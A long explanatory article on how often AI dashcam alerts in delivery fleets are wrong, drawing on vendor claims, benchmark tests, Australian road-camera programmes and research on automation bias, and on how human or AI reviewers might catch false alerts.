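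The software screened out 98.7% of the 208.4 million assessments, but only about 4% of those it passed on to a person led to a fine. If every fine was correct and the software missed no offences, it would have been wrong about roughly 2.6 million assessments. That would still make it 98.8% accurate overall, which a vendor could round up to 99%.

Some of those cases may have been real offences that the reviewers couldn't prove from the image. The count of fines also includes some that the state later withdrew, and the software can assess the same photograph twice, once for a phone and once for a seat belt. The 4% is therefore only a rough guide to precision. Recall is harder to work out because, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, the system deletes images in which the software finds nothing.

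WhichCar mentions the 137,000 manual reviews but not the 2.7 million before them. A reader could easily conclude that five in six of the software's flags were correct, but that figure describes cases a person had already checked.

A delivery fleet should not assume that 96% of its own alerts are false. Queensland can send too many cases to reviewers because no one is fined until two groups of people have reviewed the case. The Queensland Audit Office says the high number of reviews lets people check more of the software's work while its accuracy improves. A van camera that flagged drivers as readily would interrupt them all day, and few fleets would keep it.

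The Queensland software also analyzes still images, in which a dark object in a driver's hand might be a phone or a wallet. A van camera records video, which may show the driver tapping the object or putting it away, and its software can wait before issuing an alert. In 2023, Motive's phone alert required at least five seconds of use above 25 mph. The base rates differ too, because a roadside camera captures each driver for an instant and a van camera records the whole shift.

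### One driver's week

Precision describes a fleet's alerts as a whole. A driver who stops at every sign may care more about the chance of ever getting a false alert, which can be high even when the error rate is low.

Suppose a camera wrongly flags 0.1% of proper stops as violations, a tenth of the rate in the invented fleet, and a driver stops properly at 150 signs a day, or 750 a week. Both figures are hypothetical. If the errors are independent, the chance of a week without a false alert is 0.999^750, or 47%, so the driver has a 53% chance of at least one. The chance of four weeks without any is about 5%.

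Suppose a colleague with the same camera rolls through 15 of the 750 signs, and the camera catches 90% of these violations. The colleague can expect about 13.5 true alerts a week and 0.7 false ones, a precision of 95%. The precision of the careful driver's alerts is zero, because that driver committed no violations. A manager who assumes an alert is probably true because most of the fleet's alerts are true could therefore be badly wrong about the fleet's best driver.

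A DSP with 20 such careful drivers would get about 15 false alerts a week. Amazon's 2021 scorecard allowed 50 sign and signal events per 100 trips in the top tier, so these alerts would use up nearly a third of the allowance even if no driver committed a violation.

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A delivery driver often covers the same streets every day, and a sign that triggers a false alert on Monday will probably trigger another on Tuesday. The 15 false alerts might then go to three drivers, five each, while the other 17 get none. Fewer drivers would get false alerts, but the same three would get them every week until someone changed their routes or corrected the error.

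Repetition makes false alerts look more convincing. A manager may excuse one rolled stop but see five in a week as a habit. If the camera misread the same sign each time, all five alerts come from a single error. The manager could discover this by checking whether the alerts share a location, and one correction would remove them all.

### Misread images, wrong rules and innocent explanations

The simplest kind of error is misperception, where the software reports a phone that was not there or a rolled stop that did not happen. Verizon Connect's phone alert, as Lori describes it, detects a driver who "held the shape of a cell phone", and its smoking alert detects the shape of a cigarette near the face. A wallet or a pen could presumably trigger them. A reviewer can often see the mistake within seconds if the picture is clear.

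An error in the map or the rule is harder to see. If the software uses a map that still shows a 25 mph limit on a road where the limit is now 35, every van that passes at 33 mph will get a speeding alert. The software has measured the speed correctly, and a reviewer who watches the clip may agree with the alert unless a speed limit sign is in view. The same could happen if the map still shows a stop sign that the town has removed. In Queensland, 1,842 drivers wrongly received double demerit points because of a design fault, according to Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers*.

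Camera vendors also define tailgating differently. In 2023, Lytx's alert required a gap of less than 1.5 seconds for four seconds, at speeds above 25 mph. Motive and Samsara required a gap of less than one second at speeds above 35 mph, for 10 and 15 seconds respectively. A van that followed a car at 40 mph for six seconds, with a gap of 1.2 seconds, would meet Lytx's definition but not the other two. Whether such an alert counts as a mistake depends on the rule the fleet gave its drivers.

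Sometimes the software correctly detects a breach of a sound rule, but the driver has an innocent explanation. The Amazon drivers complained of being flagged for following too closely when another car had just cut in. Lori gives the example of a driver who briefly unbuckles to reach for paperwork, and says the footage can distinguish this from habitually driving unbelted. Better image recognition would not remove these alerts, since the software has recognised the image correctly.

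Vendors could still prevent some of these alerts. Verizon Connect's and Motive's software already detects when another vehicle cuts in, so either company could cancel a tailgating alert that follows within a few seconds. It would be much harder to automatically cancel an alert for a driver who turned sharply to avoid a child on the pavement.

These differences affect what a vendor means by a true alert. Suppose that in 99 of 100 tailgating alerts the gap was as short as the software reported, but in 20 of those 99 another car had just cut in front of the driver. A vendor whose staff check only the gap could honestly report 99% precision, while a manager who counted only the alerts where the driver deserved a penalty would get 79%.

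### The Virginia Tech tests of 2023

*AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023) compared cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx. In spring 2023, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute mounted all three in one truck on a closed track, where a test driver deliberately committed six kinds of violation about 39 times each (15 by day, 15 at night and nine at twilight). Motive paid for the study and chose which violations to test, while the institute designed the experiment. The table shows how often each camera warned the driver.

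| Staged violation | Motive | Samsara | Lytx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 95% | 38% | 28% |
| Texting with the phone held up | 92% | 47% | 18% |
| Texting with the phone in the lap | 53% | 15% | 8% |
| Close following | 67% | 18% | 28% |
| Rolling stop | 77% | 0% | Alert switched off |
| No seat belt | 100% | Alert not properly enabled | 100% |

Motive announced that its camera "successfully" alerted drivers 86% of the time in the study, against 21% for Samsara and 32% for Lytx. These figures measure recall, the share of unsafe behavior that triggered an alert. A camera that sounded an alert every few seconds, whatever the driver did, would have scored close to 100%. FleetOwner later described the study as claiming that Motive's alerts were quicker and more accurate than its rivals', but the percentages don't show how many alerts were false. The vendors have also had more than three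 years to improve their products since the study, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Camden and colleagues say they did not assess false alerts in depth. An experimenter noted false alarms, but these counted against a camera only if it also failed to give the correct alert. A test of false alerts would require a driver to behave correctly many times, and to do harmless things that look like violations, such as holding a sandwich or scratching an ear.

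If a camera gave no false alerts in 39 proper stops, a tester could be 95% confident only that its false positive rate was below about 7%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 proper stops with no false alerts. This is one reason to measure false alerts in working fleets, where drivers make thousands of proper stops every day.

Lytx had switched off its rolling-stop alert for all customers because it produced too many false alerts. The study's researchers learned this only by phoning the company, which had not mentioned it on its website. A driver flagged for a rolling stop before the change would have had good reason to contest the alert.

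Some of the misses may be due to how the vendors define a violation rather than to poor detection. In the close-following trials, the test driver kept a gap of about one second, which was the limit for both Motive and Samsara, so a slightly longer gap would not have counted as a violation for either. This can't explain Lytx's result, since its limit was 1.5 seconds and it still missed nearly three-quarters of the trials.

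### What vendors claim now

Motive says its current camera detects more than 20 kinds of events with "up to 99% accuracy", which means accuracy may be much lower for some kinds of alerts. The company warns buyers not to let vendors hide behind "abstract statistics", but it does not give precision, recall or false positive rates alongside the 99% figure.

Motive gave slightly more detail in 2025, when it told FleetOwner that it detected 88% to 99.5% of events with 0.5% to 12% false positives. The first range is recall. The second could be either the share of alerts that are false or the share of innocent moments that trigger an alert. If 12% of alerts are false, precision is 88%. But if a camera flagged 12% of the proper stops in the invented fleet, it would issue 1,176 false alerts alongside 180 true ones, and precision would be 13%.

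No fleet would put up with the second camera for long, so Motive probably meant the share of alerts. Even if so, its least accurate type of alert would be wrong about one time in eight. An alert with that error rate would be acceptable as a spoken reminder to buckle up but hard to defend as the sole basis for cutting a driver's pay.

It is also unclear whether "up to 99%" describes the software alone or the alerts that reach a manager after Motive's reviewers have removed some false ones. Motive argues that "unvalidated AI floods safety queues" and that accuracy requires a "human backstop". It has an interest in saying so because it sells human review, but it also sees more alerts than almost anyone. A customer who opts out of the review should not expect the same precision.

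Motive also cites a 2026 white paper it sponsored, for which the research firm IDC interviewed six organisations that use Motive's cameras. They reported 50% higher accuracy than with other vendors they had tried. If Motive's accuracy was 99% and the comparison is a simple ratio, the other vendors' accuracy would be 66%. But all six had chosen Motive, and their impressions can't replace a count of true and false alerts.

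If Netradyne's figure of about 99% is the share of alerts that are correct, and if it holds for each kind of alert in ordinary delivery work, most of the complaints Amazon drivers made to Vice in 2021 are out of date. Both conditions are plausible but unconfirmed.

### How software can avoid false alerts

Camera software makes mistakes partly because it analyses so many frames. At 16 frames a second, a camera analyses 57,600 an hour, so an error rate of 0.1% would produce about 58 mistakes an hour. Software therefore usually issues an alert only after several suspicious frames in a row.

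*Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (Ahsani and Khalaj, 2025) measured how much this helps. The system it describes runs on inexpensive computers and sorts each frame into one of 17 behaviours. It issues an alert only if the model's confidence in the same behaviour stays at 0.75 or higher for about a second. The model was also trained to recognise harmless actions that resemble violations, such as touching one's hair or using the control panel, so that these need not be labelled as phone use or normal driving.

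| Version of the system | False alerts per minute |
|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 1.80 |
| Look-alike actions only | 1.20 |
| One-second wait only | 0.55 |
| Both safeguards | 0.30 |

Together, the safeguards removed five-sixths of the false alerts, but the remaining 0.30 a minute is still 18 an hour, or 144 in an eight-hour shift. Commercial cameras are presumably far more accurate than this prototype, since fleets would be unlikely to buy them otherwise. The experiment is more useful for showing what causes false alerts. Many came from brief movements, which the system filtered out by waiting a short time before alerting. Others came from ordinary actions that looked like violations. A longer wait would filter out more false alerts, but the system would then miss short violations and warn drivers later.

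### Video-language models

Some newer systems send a clip to a general model that can describe what happens in it. Such a model could in principle detect innocent explanations, such as a car cutting in or a bush hiding the sign. Published test results are mixed, and the tests mostly use models that are small or well behind the current leaders.

In *Multi-Frame Vision-Language Model for Long-form Reasoning in Driver Behavior Analysis* (Takato, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2024), a model without special training answered 43.4% of questions about dashcam clips correctly. Training on footage from both the road-facing and driver-facing cameras raised this to 67.7%.

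*InCarEmo* (2026) compares several models on detecting fatigue and distractions such as drinking and smoking. For distraction, GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, had a precision of 30%, and the larger of two Qwen models had 42%. A small model trained on the study's own data had a recall of 86% and a precision of 78%, so about one in five of its distraction reports was false. Its precision might be lower in a van, where drivers spend most of their time doing nothing wrong.

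Wrong details also matter if a manager reads the model's description instead of watching the clip. *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* (Sakajo, Takato and colleagues, 2025) describes two small models trained on clips from a pair of cameras. In one test clip, a driver rolled through an icy intersection at 8 mph. Both models' descriptions correctly included the rolling stop but gave the speed as 10 mph. One described the road as dry, and the other included aggressive language by the driver, which the expert-checked description does not mention.

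The violation in that case was real, so a reviewer who checked only whether the driver had stopped would confirm the alert. The invented bad language could still lead to a harsher penalty. Sakajo and colleagues also looked at the clips that all their models handled badly. A third of these showed good driving, but the models suggested improvements anyway. In some clips of vehicles turning, even the trained models mentioned stop signs that were not there.

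Part of the problem may have been that Sakajo and colleagues gave the models only two frames of video a second. When Bhat and colleagues varied the frame rate for their collision detector, its overall accuracy rose from 41% at one frame a second to 66% at 15 and 76% at 30. Detecting a rolling stop may take fewer frames a second because it lasts longer than a collision, but the difference between a full stop and a very slow roll can be brief.

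Today's leading models would probably do better on all these tests. To learn whether they are good enough to replace a human check, a fleet would have to try them on a large set of its own clips, mostly of drivers doing nothing wrong, and count the false reports.

### Darkness, glasses and skin tone

Lighting strongly affected some of the Virginia Tech results. Lytx's camera detected 73% of the staged phone calls by day but none at twilight or at night. Motive's caught 87% of rolling stops by day and 60% at night. A camera that misses more violations at night does not necessarily issue more false alerts, but it could still make scores unfair, because a driver who uses a phone by day would collect alerts while one who does so at night would not.

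Newer cameras may have narrowed the gap between day and night error rates. Verizon Connect's cameras use infrared sensors to detect seat belts and posture in the dark, according to Lori. Motive says that rain, snow, glare and darkness can cause problems for any camera, and that it trains its models on footage from varied conditions. Neither source gives separate error rates for day and night.

Glasses are a particular concern for alerts that depend on the driver's gaze. The test driver in Virginia wore glasses in every trial, so the study can't show whether they made a difference. He was also white, and for the seat belt trials he wore a white shirt so that the dark belt would stand out. Camden and colleagues warn that results might differ for other drivers and clothing. The perfect seat belt scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the cameras would detect a dark belt against a dark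 uniform.

Error rates might also differ by drivers' skin tone, but the evidence is indirect. *TrustSkin* (2025) notes that researchers have studied skin-tone bias extensively in face recognition but much less in software that reads facial expressions, which some driver-monitoring systems use. Skin tone is hard to measure from images because lighting changes how it appears. The limited research is a reason to test fleet cameras for bias, but it does not show that they are biased.

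Ahsani and Khalaj's training images included people with sunglasses, hats and face masks, in daylight and darkness, but their published results combine all these conditions. They recommend that developers check whether accuracy differs by skin tone, eyewear, head coverings and lighting, because an average can hide poor accuracy for one group of drivers.

Even a small difference in false alert rates between groups of drivers could matter over a week. In the example with 750 proper stops, a rate of 0.1% gave a driver a 53% chance of at least one false alert. If the rate were 0.3% for drivers who wear a certain kind of sunglasses, each would have about a 90% chance. Those drivers would have a reasonable complaint even though the software would be right about 99.7% of their proper stops.

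### What fleets and vendors could publish

The vendor claims discussed here do not give precision for each kind of alert or show how it varies with lighting and the driver's appearance. They also omit the threshold and the mix of clips used to produce the headline figure. Motive could publish the share of alerts its reviewers reject, which would show how much of the reported accuracy depends on their review.

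Public bodies also sometimes don't disclose error rates. In Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), a member asked the transport minister for the seat belt cameras' false positive and false negative rates, and for the share of fines that drivers contested successfully. The reply gave none of these figures and referred questions about procedures to the state's treasurer.

A delivery company could measure how often its alerts are wrong without waiting for its vendor. It could draw 400 alerts of one kind at random and have people who don't know the drivers label each one as true or false. The margin of error would be about five percentage points either way if 65% were true, and about one point if 99% were. Watching 400 ten-second clips once would take a little over an hour. Labelling them would take longer, especially if the reviewers also recorded whether each false alert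 came from a misread image or a wrong rule, and whether the driver had an innocent explanation for each true one.

The company should measure precision, the share of alerts that are true, separately for each kind of alert that can cost a driver money. Suppose it issues 900 seat belt alerts, of which 99% are true, and 100 phone alerts, of which 60% are true. Overall precision is about 95%, but a driver penalised for using a phone has a 40% chance of being innocent. To find out what the camera misses, the company would also need to check random footage that produced no alert, which raises the same privacy objections as any other viewing of drivers at work.

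## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A fleet that knows how many of its alerts are false still has to find out how many of those its reviewers would catch. In the hypothetical fleet described earlier, the manager receives 278 alerts in a month, and 98 are false. A manager who clicks "confirm" on every alert penalises drivers for 98 proper stops, just as the software alone would have. The review only delays the penalties by a few days and makes them appear to have a person's approval.

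Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms, and finds little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. Reviewers often follow wrong recommendations and override correct ones. Oversight rules can therefore make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and they shift the blame for its mistakes to the employee who was supposed to catch them.

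Green gives the example of a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a clearly incorrect face recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. A DSP manager could likewise be blamed for a mistake by Netradyne's camera under a rule that Amazon wrote. Supporters of confirmation want a named person to answer for each penalty, but that person may have little control over the system.

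Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't look up the answer, but a reviewer can usually see from a clip whether a van stopped at a stop sign. Reviewers who see only alerts also can't penalise a driver the software didn't flag, so even careless review produces no more false penalties than automatic discipline does, provided the company changes nothing else. But Green warns of a false sense of security, which might lead a company that trusts its reviewers to loosen the camera's threshold or make the penalties harsher.

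### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to act on a wrong warning. Only wrong warnings matter when a manager reviews alerts, because the manager never sees violations the camera missed.

One of the largest measured effects of wrong AI suggestions on human reviewers comes from radiology. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI system's suggested ratings, 12 of which, out of 40, were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

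The effect would probably be smaller for most camera alerts, because a clip of a rolling stop is much easier to read than a mammogram. It might be closer in size to the mammogram effect when a driver is holding a dark object, because the label "phone use" could lead the reviewer to see a phone.

Removing the word "AI" from the screen may not help. In another experiment in the same paper, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. Reviewers seem to be influenced by seeing a verdict, whatever its source, and an event record headed "phone use" gives them one before the clip starts.

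Whether reviewers make their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's also matters. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports that readers of medical images rely too heavily on a computer's marks, especially when the marks are there from the start rather than after the reader's first decision. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and the general public identified aircraft before they saw an AI's advice. The advice led them to switch to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates are far lower than those for the radiologists, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to order alone.

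*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks, while all four that found no bias used experts doing work that resembled their jobs. This is encouraging for a fleet whose reviewers know the routes and have time to do the work properly, but a dispatcher clearing a list of alerts at the end of a shift may behave more like the online workers.

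Reviewers may not take more care when a driver's job is at risk. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people tended to defer to a wrong AI slightly more when the stakes were higher, though this was a trend and not a firm result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A fleet therefore cannot use any single figure from these experiments to predict how its own reviewers will perform.

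### Rare errors and time pressure

When cameras are accurate, reviewers may miss the few errors they make, because people often miss things they rarely see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

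Someone reviewing alerts is looking for false ones. If 99% of a camera's alerts are true, the reviewer sees one false alert in every hundred clips and may stop expecting any. The accurate camera is still better for the fleet as a whole because it produces far fewer false alerts to miss, but a reviewer is less likely to notice when a driver does get one.

Checking a clip differs from these searches because the reviewer knows which moment to look at and has one question to answer. The effect may therefore be weaker, though researchers have also found it with moving images and driving hazards.

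The low-prevalence effect is also hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, and having two people search gave mixed results. A fleet that makes its reviewers watch each clip to the end may therefore gain less than it hopes.

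A stricter threshold can also leave errors that are harder to recognise. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) gave 801 untrained people pairs of faces, including pairs that one of four commercial systems had wrongly matched. The reviewers did not see the systems' decisions and had no time limit. They caught some of the false matches, but fewer of those that had passed a stricter threshold, and their success varied with the system.

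Automation bias can't explain this result, because the reviewers weren't shown the system's verdict. The false matches that passed a strict threshold also looked more alike to people. A strict phone detector might similarly give false alerts for black wallets but not for sandwiches, and the wallets would also fool many reviewers. The comparison is loose, since Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest pairs at each threshold and face photos don't show movement, which could help a viewer.

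Time pressure makes people rely more on automated systems. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a system they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Seeing the verdict improved their accuracy overall, most when they had only two seconds. When the verdict was wrong, it made them less accurate at every time limit, even though they had already given their own answer.

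The faces in the ten-second condition stayed on screen for as long as a Samsara clip lasts and then disappeared, whereas a fleet reviewer can replay the video. The researchers had run an earlier version with an easier set of faces, and the effects were not statistically significant. Time pressure may therefore matter less when an alert is easy to judge.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned initially correct assessments because of the AI's wrong estimates at a rate of about 7%. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier findings on time pressure conflict. The experts were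 also estimating a proportion, while most driver alerts need a yes or no.

### Experiments closer to reviewing a clip

The experiment most like video review used teaching videos. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored 12 videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and said how far they agreed. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, which left 26 usable planted errors. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

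The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous but only 40% of those that were too harsh, and a false alert is a harsh error. They caught larger errors more often, finding 55% of the scores that were off by four points on the five-point scale and 29% of those off by two.

A 44% catch rate would be poor protection for a driver, but reviewers may catch more errors in camera alerts, because whether a van stopped is less open to opinion than whether a lesson is well paced. The experts missed many of the AI's errors, but they rarely changed their own scores after seeing the AI's, whether it was right or wrong. A fleet could use this by having reviewers record what they saw before showing them the alert, instead of asking only whether they agree with it.

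Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment, though with tables instead of video. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying a definition to spot, even though the definitions were on the screen.

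Fleet reviewers may have the same difficulty. Seeing that an object flagged as a phone is a wallet is like spotting a swapped digit. Judging a tailgating alert after another car has cut in is more like applying a definition, because the reviewer has to know whether the fleet's rule has an exception for cut-ins.

Extra effort also discouraged corrections. Beck and colleagues required half the workers to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and those workers rejected fewer figures. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Fleets may want a written reason for every dismissed alert to guard against favouritism, but if confirming takes only one click, reviewers will probably confirm more alerts. Requiring a sentence for either decision would remove the difference in effort.

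A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A manager who persuaded the company to buy the cameras may therefore not be the best person to review their alerts.

### Road cameras in Queensland and Victoria

Road cameras provide the nearest evidence from real enforcement, since reviewers look for the same phone and seat belt violations before a penalty takes effect. In Queensland, people check each possible offence at three separate points, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022). The software crops the image to hide the vehicle's identity, which makes it harder to favour anyone. Fined drivers also get the pictures and can challenge the fine in court. The law provides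 for an authorised officer to decide on the offence before a fine goes out, according to the department's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024).

The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) examined a similar programme in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026). An employee of the contractor, Jenoptik, first checks each image that the software selects. A team leader then confirms that the camera session was valid, for example that the camera was in the right place. Next, two employees judge the image independently, and a team leader decides if they disagree. Doubtful cases can go to Victoria Police, which makes the final decision on every fine.

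For every 1,000 vehicles photographed between July 2023 and September 2025, the software sent 147 images to Jenoptik's reviewers. They rejected about 95% of these and passed seven to the police, who issued six fines. The reviewers were clearly not approving flags automatically. The same is true in Queensland, where only about 4% of the cases sent to reviewers led to a fine.

VAGO found that the verification process was working as intended and reduced the risk of incorrect fines. Reviewers may reject an image they are unsure about, and they meet the police to discuss difficult ones. The police also have reason to be careful, because they bear the cost and risk when a driver contests a fine in court. DSP managers rarely face a comparable cost or risk when they wrongly dock a bonus.

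The audit does not report how many fines were wrong, so it is stronger evidence that the process is sound than that its results are accurate. It also found that the state's justice department relied on Jenoptik's own figures for some of its 21 performance indicators without verifying them. The department accepted a recommendation to check them independently. A fleet that buys review from its camera vendor has the same problem if only the vendor measures the quality of that review.

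These programmes also don't show how reviewers would handle alerts from an accurate van camera. Reviewers in Victoria expect most images to show no offence. If 99% of alerts were correct, reviewers would expect nearly every driver to be guilty, and the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss what rarely appears, would make them more likely to miss the innocent ones.

### A correct image and a wrong penalty

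Human reviewers missed Queensland's double-penalty error because nobody was checking whether points should be doubled. Drivers there can receive double demerit points for a second phone or seat belt offence within a year. Between November 2021 and August 2023, the system wrongly doubled the points of 1,842 drivers after cameras detected passengers without seat belts. According to Information Age, 121 drivers had their licences suspended as a result, and another 632 went onto good behaviour bonds.

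The passengers had been unbelted, and the state's transport minister said the fines were correct. The design fault was in the rule for doubling the points. Officers reviewing the images could only decide whether an offence had occurred, so looking more carefully would not have caught the error. It lasted 22 months before the state announced it would reverse the points.

Fleet scorecards could fail in the same way. Amazon's 2021 scorecard counted one red-light violation as ten stop-sign violations. If the software recorded a rolled stop as a red-light violation, or counted one event twice, a reviewer who saw only the clip might correctly confirm that the driver had committed a violation, but the driver would still lose a bonus because the score was wrong. Someone also has to check the penalty, for instance by recalculating a sample of scores by hand each month and reviewing every case where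 a driver is about to lose a shift or a job.

### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs enough video to see what caused the alert. A ten-second clip may start after another car has already cut in, or end before the driver puts a wallet back in a pocket. The fleet should let the reviewer request footage from before and after the alert. The reviewer should make that request quickly because the camera eventually overwrites any footage it hasn't uploaded.

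The reviewer should make a first judgement before seeing the AI's label. For example, the reviewer could record what the driver was holding, or whether the wheels stopped, and only then see the alert. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests this order for face matching, and Green considers it promising. It is only a partial remedy, because participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment still followed wrong verdicts after giving their own answers.

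Another weakness of hiding the label is that reviewers still know the software flagged something if every clip in the queue comes from an alert. Mixing in some clips that produced no alert would make it harder to guess which ones were flagged, but reviewers would then also watch drivers the fleet had no reason to check.

Some evidence favours showing reviewers the AI's verdict first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites a study in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding. The time saved could matter in an emergency room, but a fleet that pays bonuses weekly can usually spare a few extra seconds per review.

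Reviewers also need the power to dismiss an alert that meets the software's rule when the driver was not at fault, such as a tailgating alert caused by another driver. If the event stays on Amazon's scorecard after the DSP manager dismisses it, the dismissal protects the driver only from penalties that the DSP controls.

Quotas are harmful in either direction. A target number of clips per hour creates the time pressure that makes people rely on the machine. A minimum number of dismissals would be no better, because when almost all alerts are true, careful and lazy reviewers have nearly the same approval rate. If 99% of a camera's alerts are true, a perfect reviewer will confirm 99% of them, and one who confirms everything will confirm 100%. This is also a problem for the official guidance Green describes, which treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is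 really automated, an idea that matters for the legal tests of meaningful review.

The reviewer should hear the driver's account after making a first judgement and before the decision. The driver may know that a hedge hides a sign or that the flagged object was a diary, and the reviewer can check the footage for evidence of this. Hearing the account first could bias the reviewer as easily as seeing the AI's label, especially if the reviewer likes the driver.

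### Testing reviewers with seeded clips

A fleet can test its reviewers by adding clips to the queue whose correct answers it already knows. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Becker and colleagues explain that screeners learn at once when they have found one, and that U.S. screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

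Seeded clips may also make reviewers more alert. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the real trials contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added trials with known answers and feedback. Further experiments suggested that the added trials helped mainly by making targets seem more common, and only with targets that resembled the seeded ones. A fleet that seeded only clips of wallets might therefore make its reviewers better at spotting wallets, but not at noticing that a stop sign faces another road.

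Suppose a fleet shows a reviewer 40 seeded false alerts and 40 seeded true ones over several weeks, mixed with real alerts. The reviewer dismisses 30 of the false alerts, a catch rate of 75%, and 2 of the true alerts, an error rate of 5%. The fleet needs both figures because a reviewer who dismissed everything would have a perfect catch rate. With only 40 false alerts in the test, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 86%.

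The table applies these rates to the 180 true and 98 false alerts in the invented fleet. For comparison, it includes a reviewer who performs like the experts who checked the teaching videos.

| Reviewer | True alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | Share of penalties that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| Matches the *EduPanel* experts | 162 | 55 | 25% |
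| Catches 75% in the seeded test | 171 | about 25 | 13% |

The reviewer in the last row prevents about 73 false penalties a month but lets nine real violations go. That seems worthwhile when the penalty is a lost bonus, but one wrong penalty in eight would still be far too many if the penalty were dismissal.

Seeded clips have to look like ordinary ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The fleet could use false alerts it has already investigated, or film volunteers scratching their chins and holding sandwiches. It must keep the results off any real driver's record. It should also include clips where the image is right but the rule is wrong, since the workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues missed most such errors.

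### A second AI model as reviewer

A second model could check every alert in seconds without tiring. The main commercial example is Motive's Event Validation Engine. *Accurate AI saves lives*, published by Motive, says the engine removes false positives so that drivers "aren't unfairly penalized". Motive's safety team then reviews the engine's work on possible collisions. The company does not report what share of false alerts the engine catches or what share of true alerts it wrongly removes.

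Such an engine can plausibly catch many misread images. The model in the van has to run quickly on a small device, while one on a server can use more computing power and analyze the whole clip. It could detect that the "phone" was a hand passing the driver's face, or that the van came to a full stop a moment after the camera's alert. It can't correct an out-of-date map unless it has a better one, or account for the driver's explanation unless someone supplies it.

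How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the camera's model. Suppose it normally rejects 90% of false alerts and, for simplicity, never rejects a true one. If its mistakes are unrelated to the camera's, only about 10 of the invented fleet's 98 false alerts get through, and precision rises from 65% to 95%. If both models misread half of those 98 scenes in the same way, perhaps because both mistake a yield sign seen from behind for a stop sign, all 49 of those alerts get through, along with about five others, and precision rises only to 77%.

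Models can make the same mistakes if they learned from similar footage or if the same people labelled it. Using a model from another company should help, but may not be enough. Dong and colleagues tested Gemini and GPT versions of their AI judge of teaching videos. Only the Gemini version overrated visual qualities overall, but both overrated factual accuracy, by 0.83 and 0.66 points on a five-point scale, so checking one model's ratings with the other would often have repeated that error.

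A second model may also confirm alerts too readily. *VESSI* (2026) used frames from surveillance footage to test four models that answer questions about images. The models that flagged suspicious activity more often in crime videos also raised more false alerts on normal footage. All four are well behind today's leading models, but the test is worth running on any second reviewer, because one that confirms 99% of true alerts is of little use if it also confirms most of the false ones.

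Motive's engine sends low-confidence clips to human reviewers, which is a sensible way to divide the work. The study of human–AI teaming in face matching recommends something similar, because more of its algorithm's errors fell close to the cutoff between a match and a mismatch. Dividing the work this way may also help with the low-prevalence effect, since false alerts should make up a much larger share of the doubtful clips than of the full set, and reviewers would have reason to expect them.

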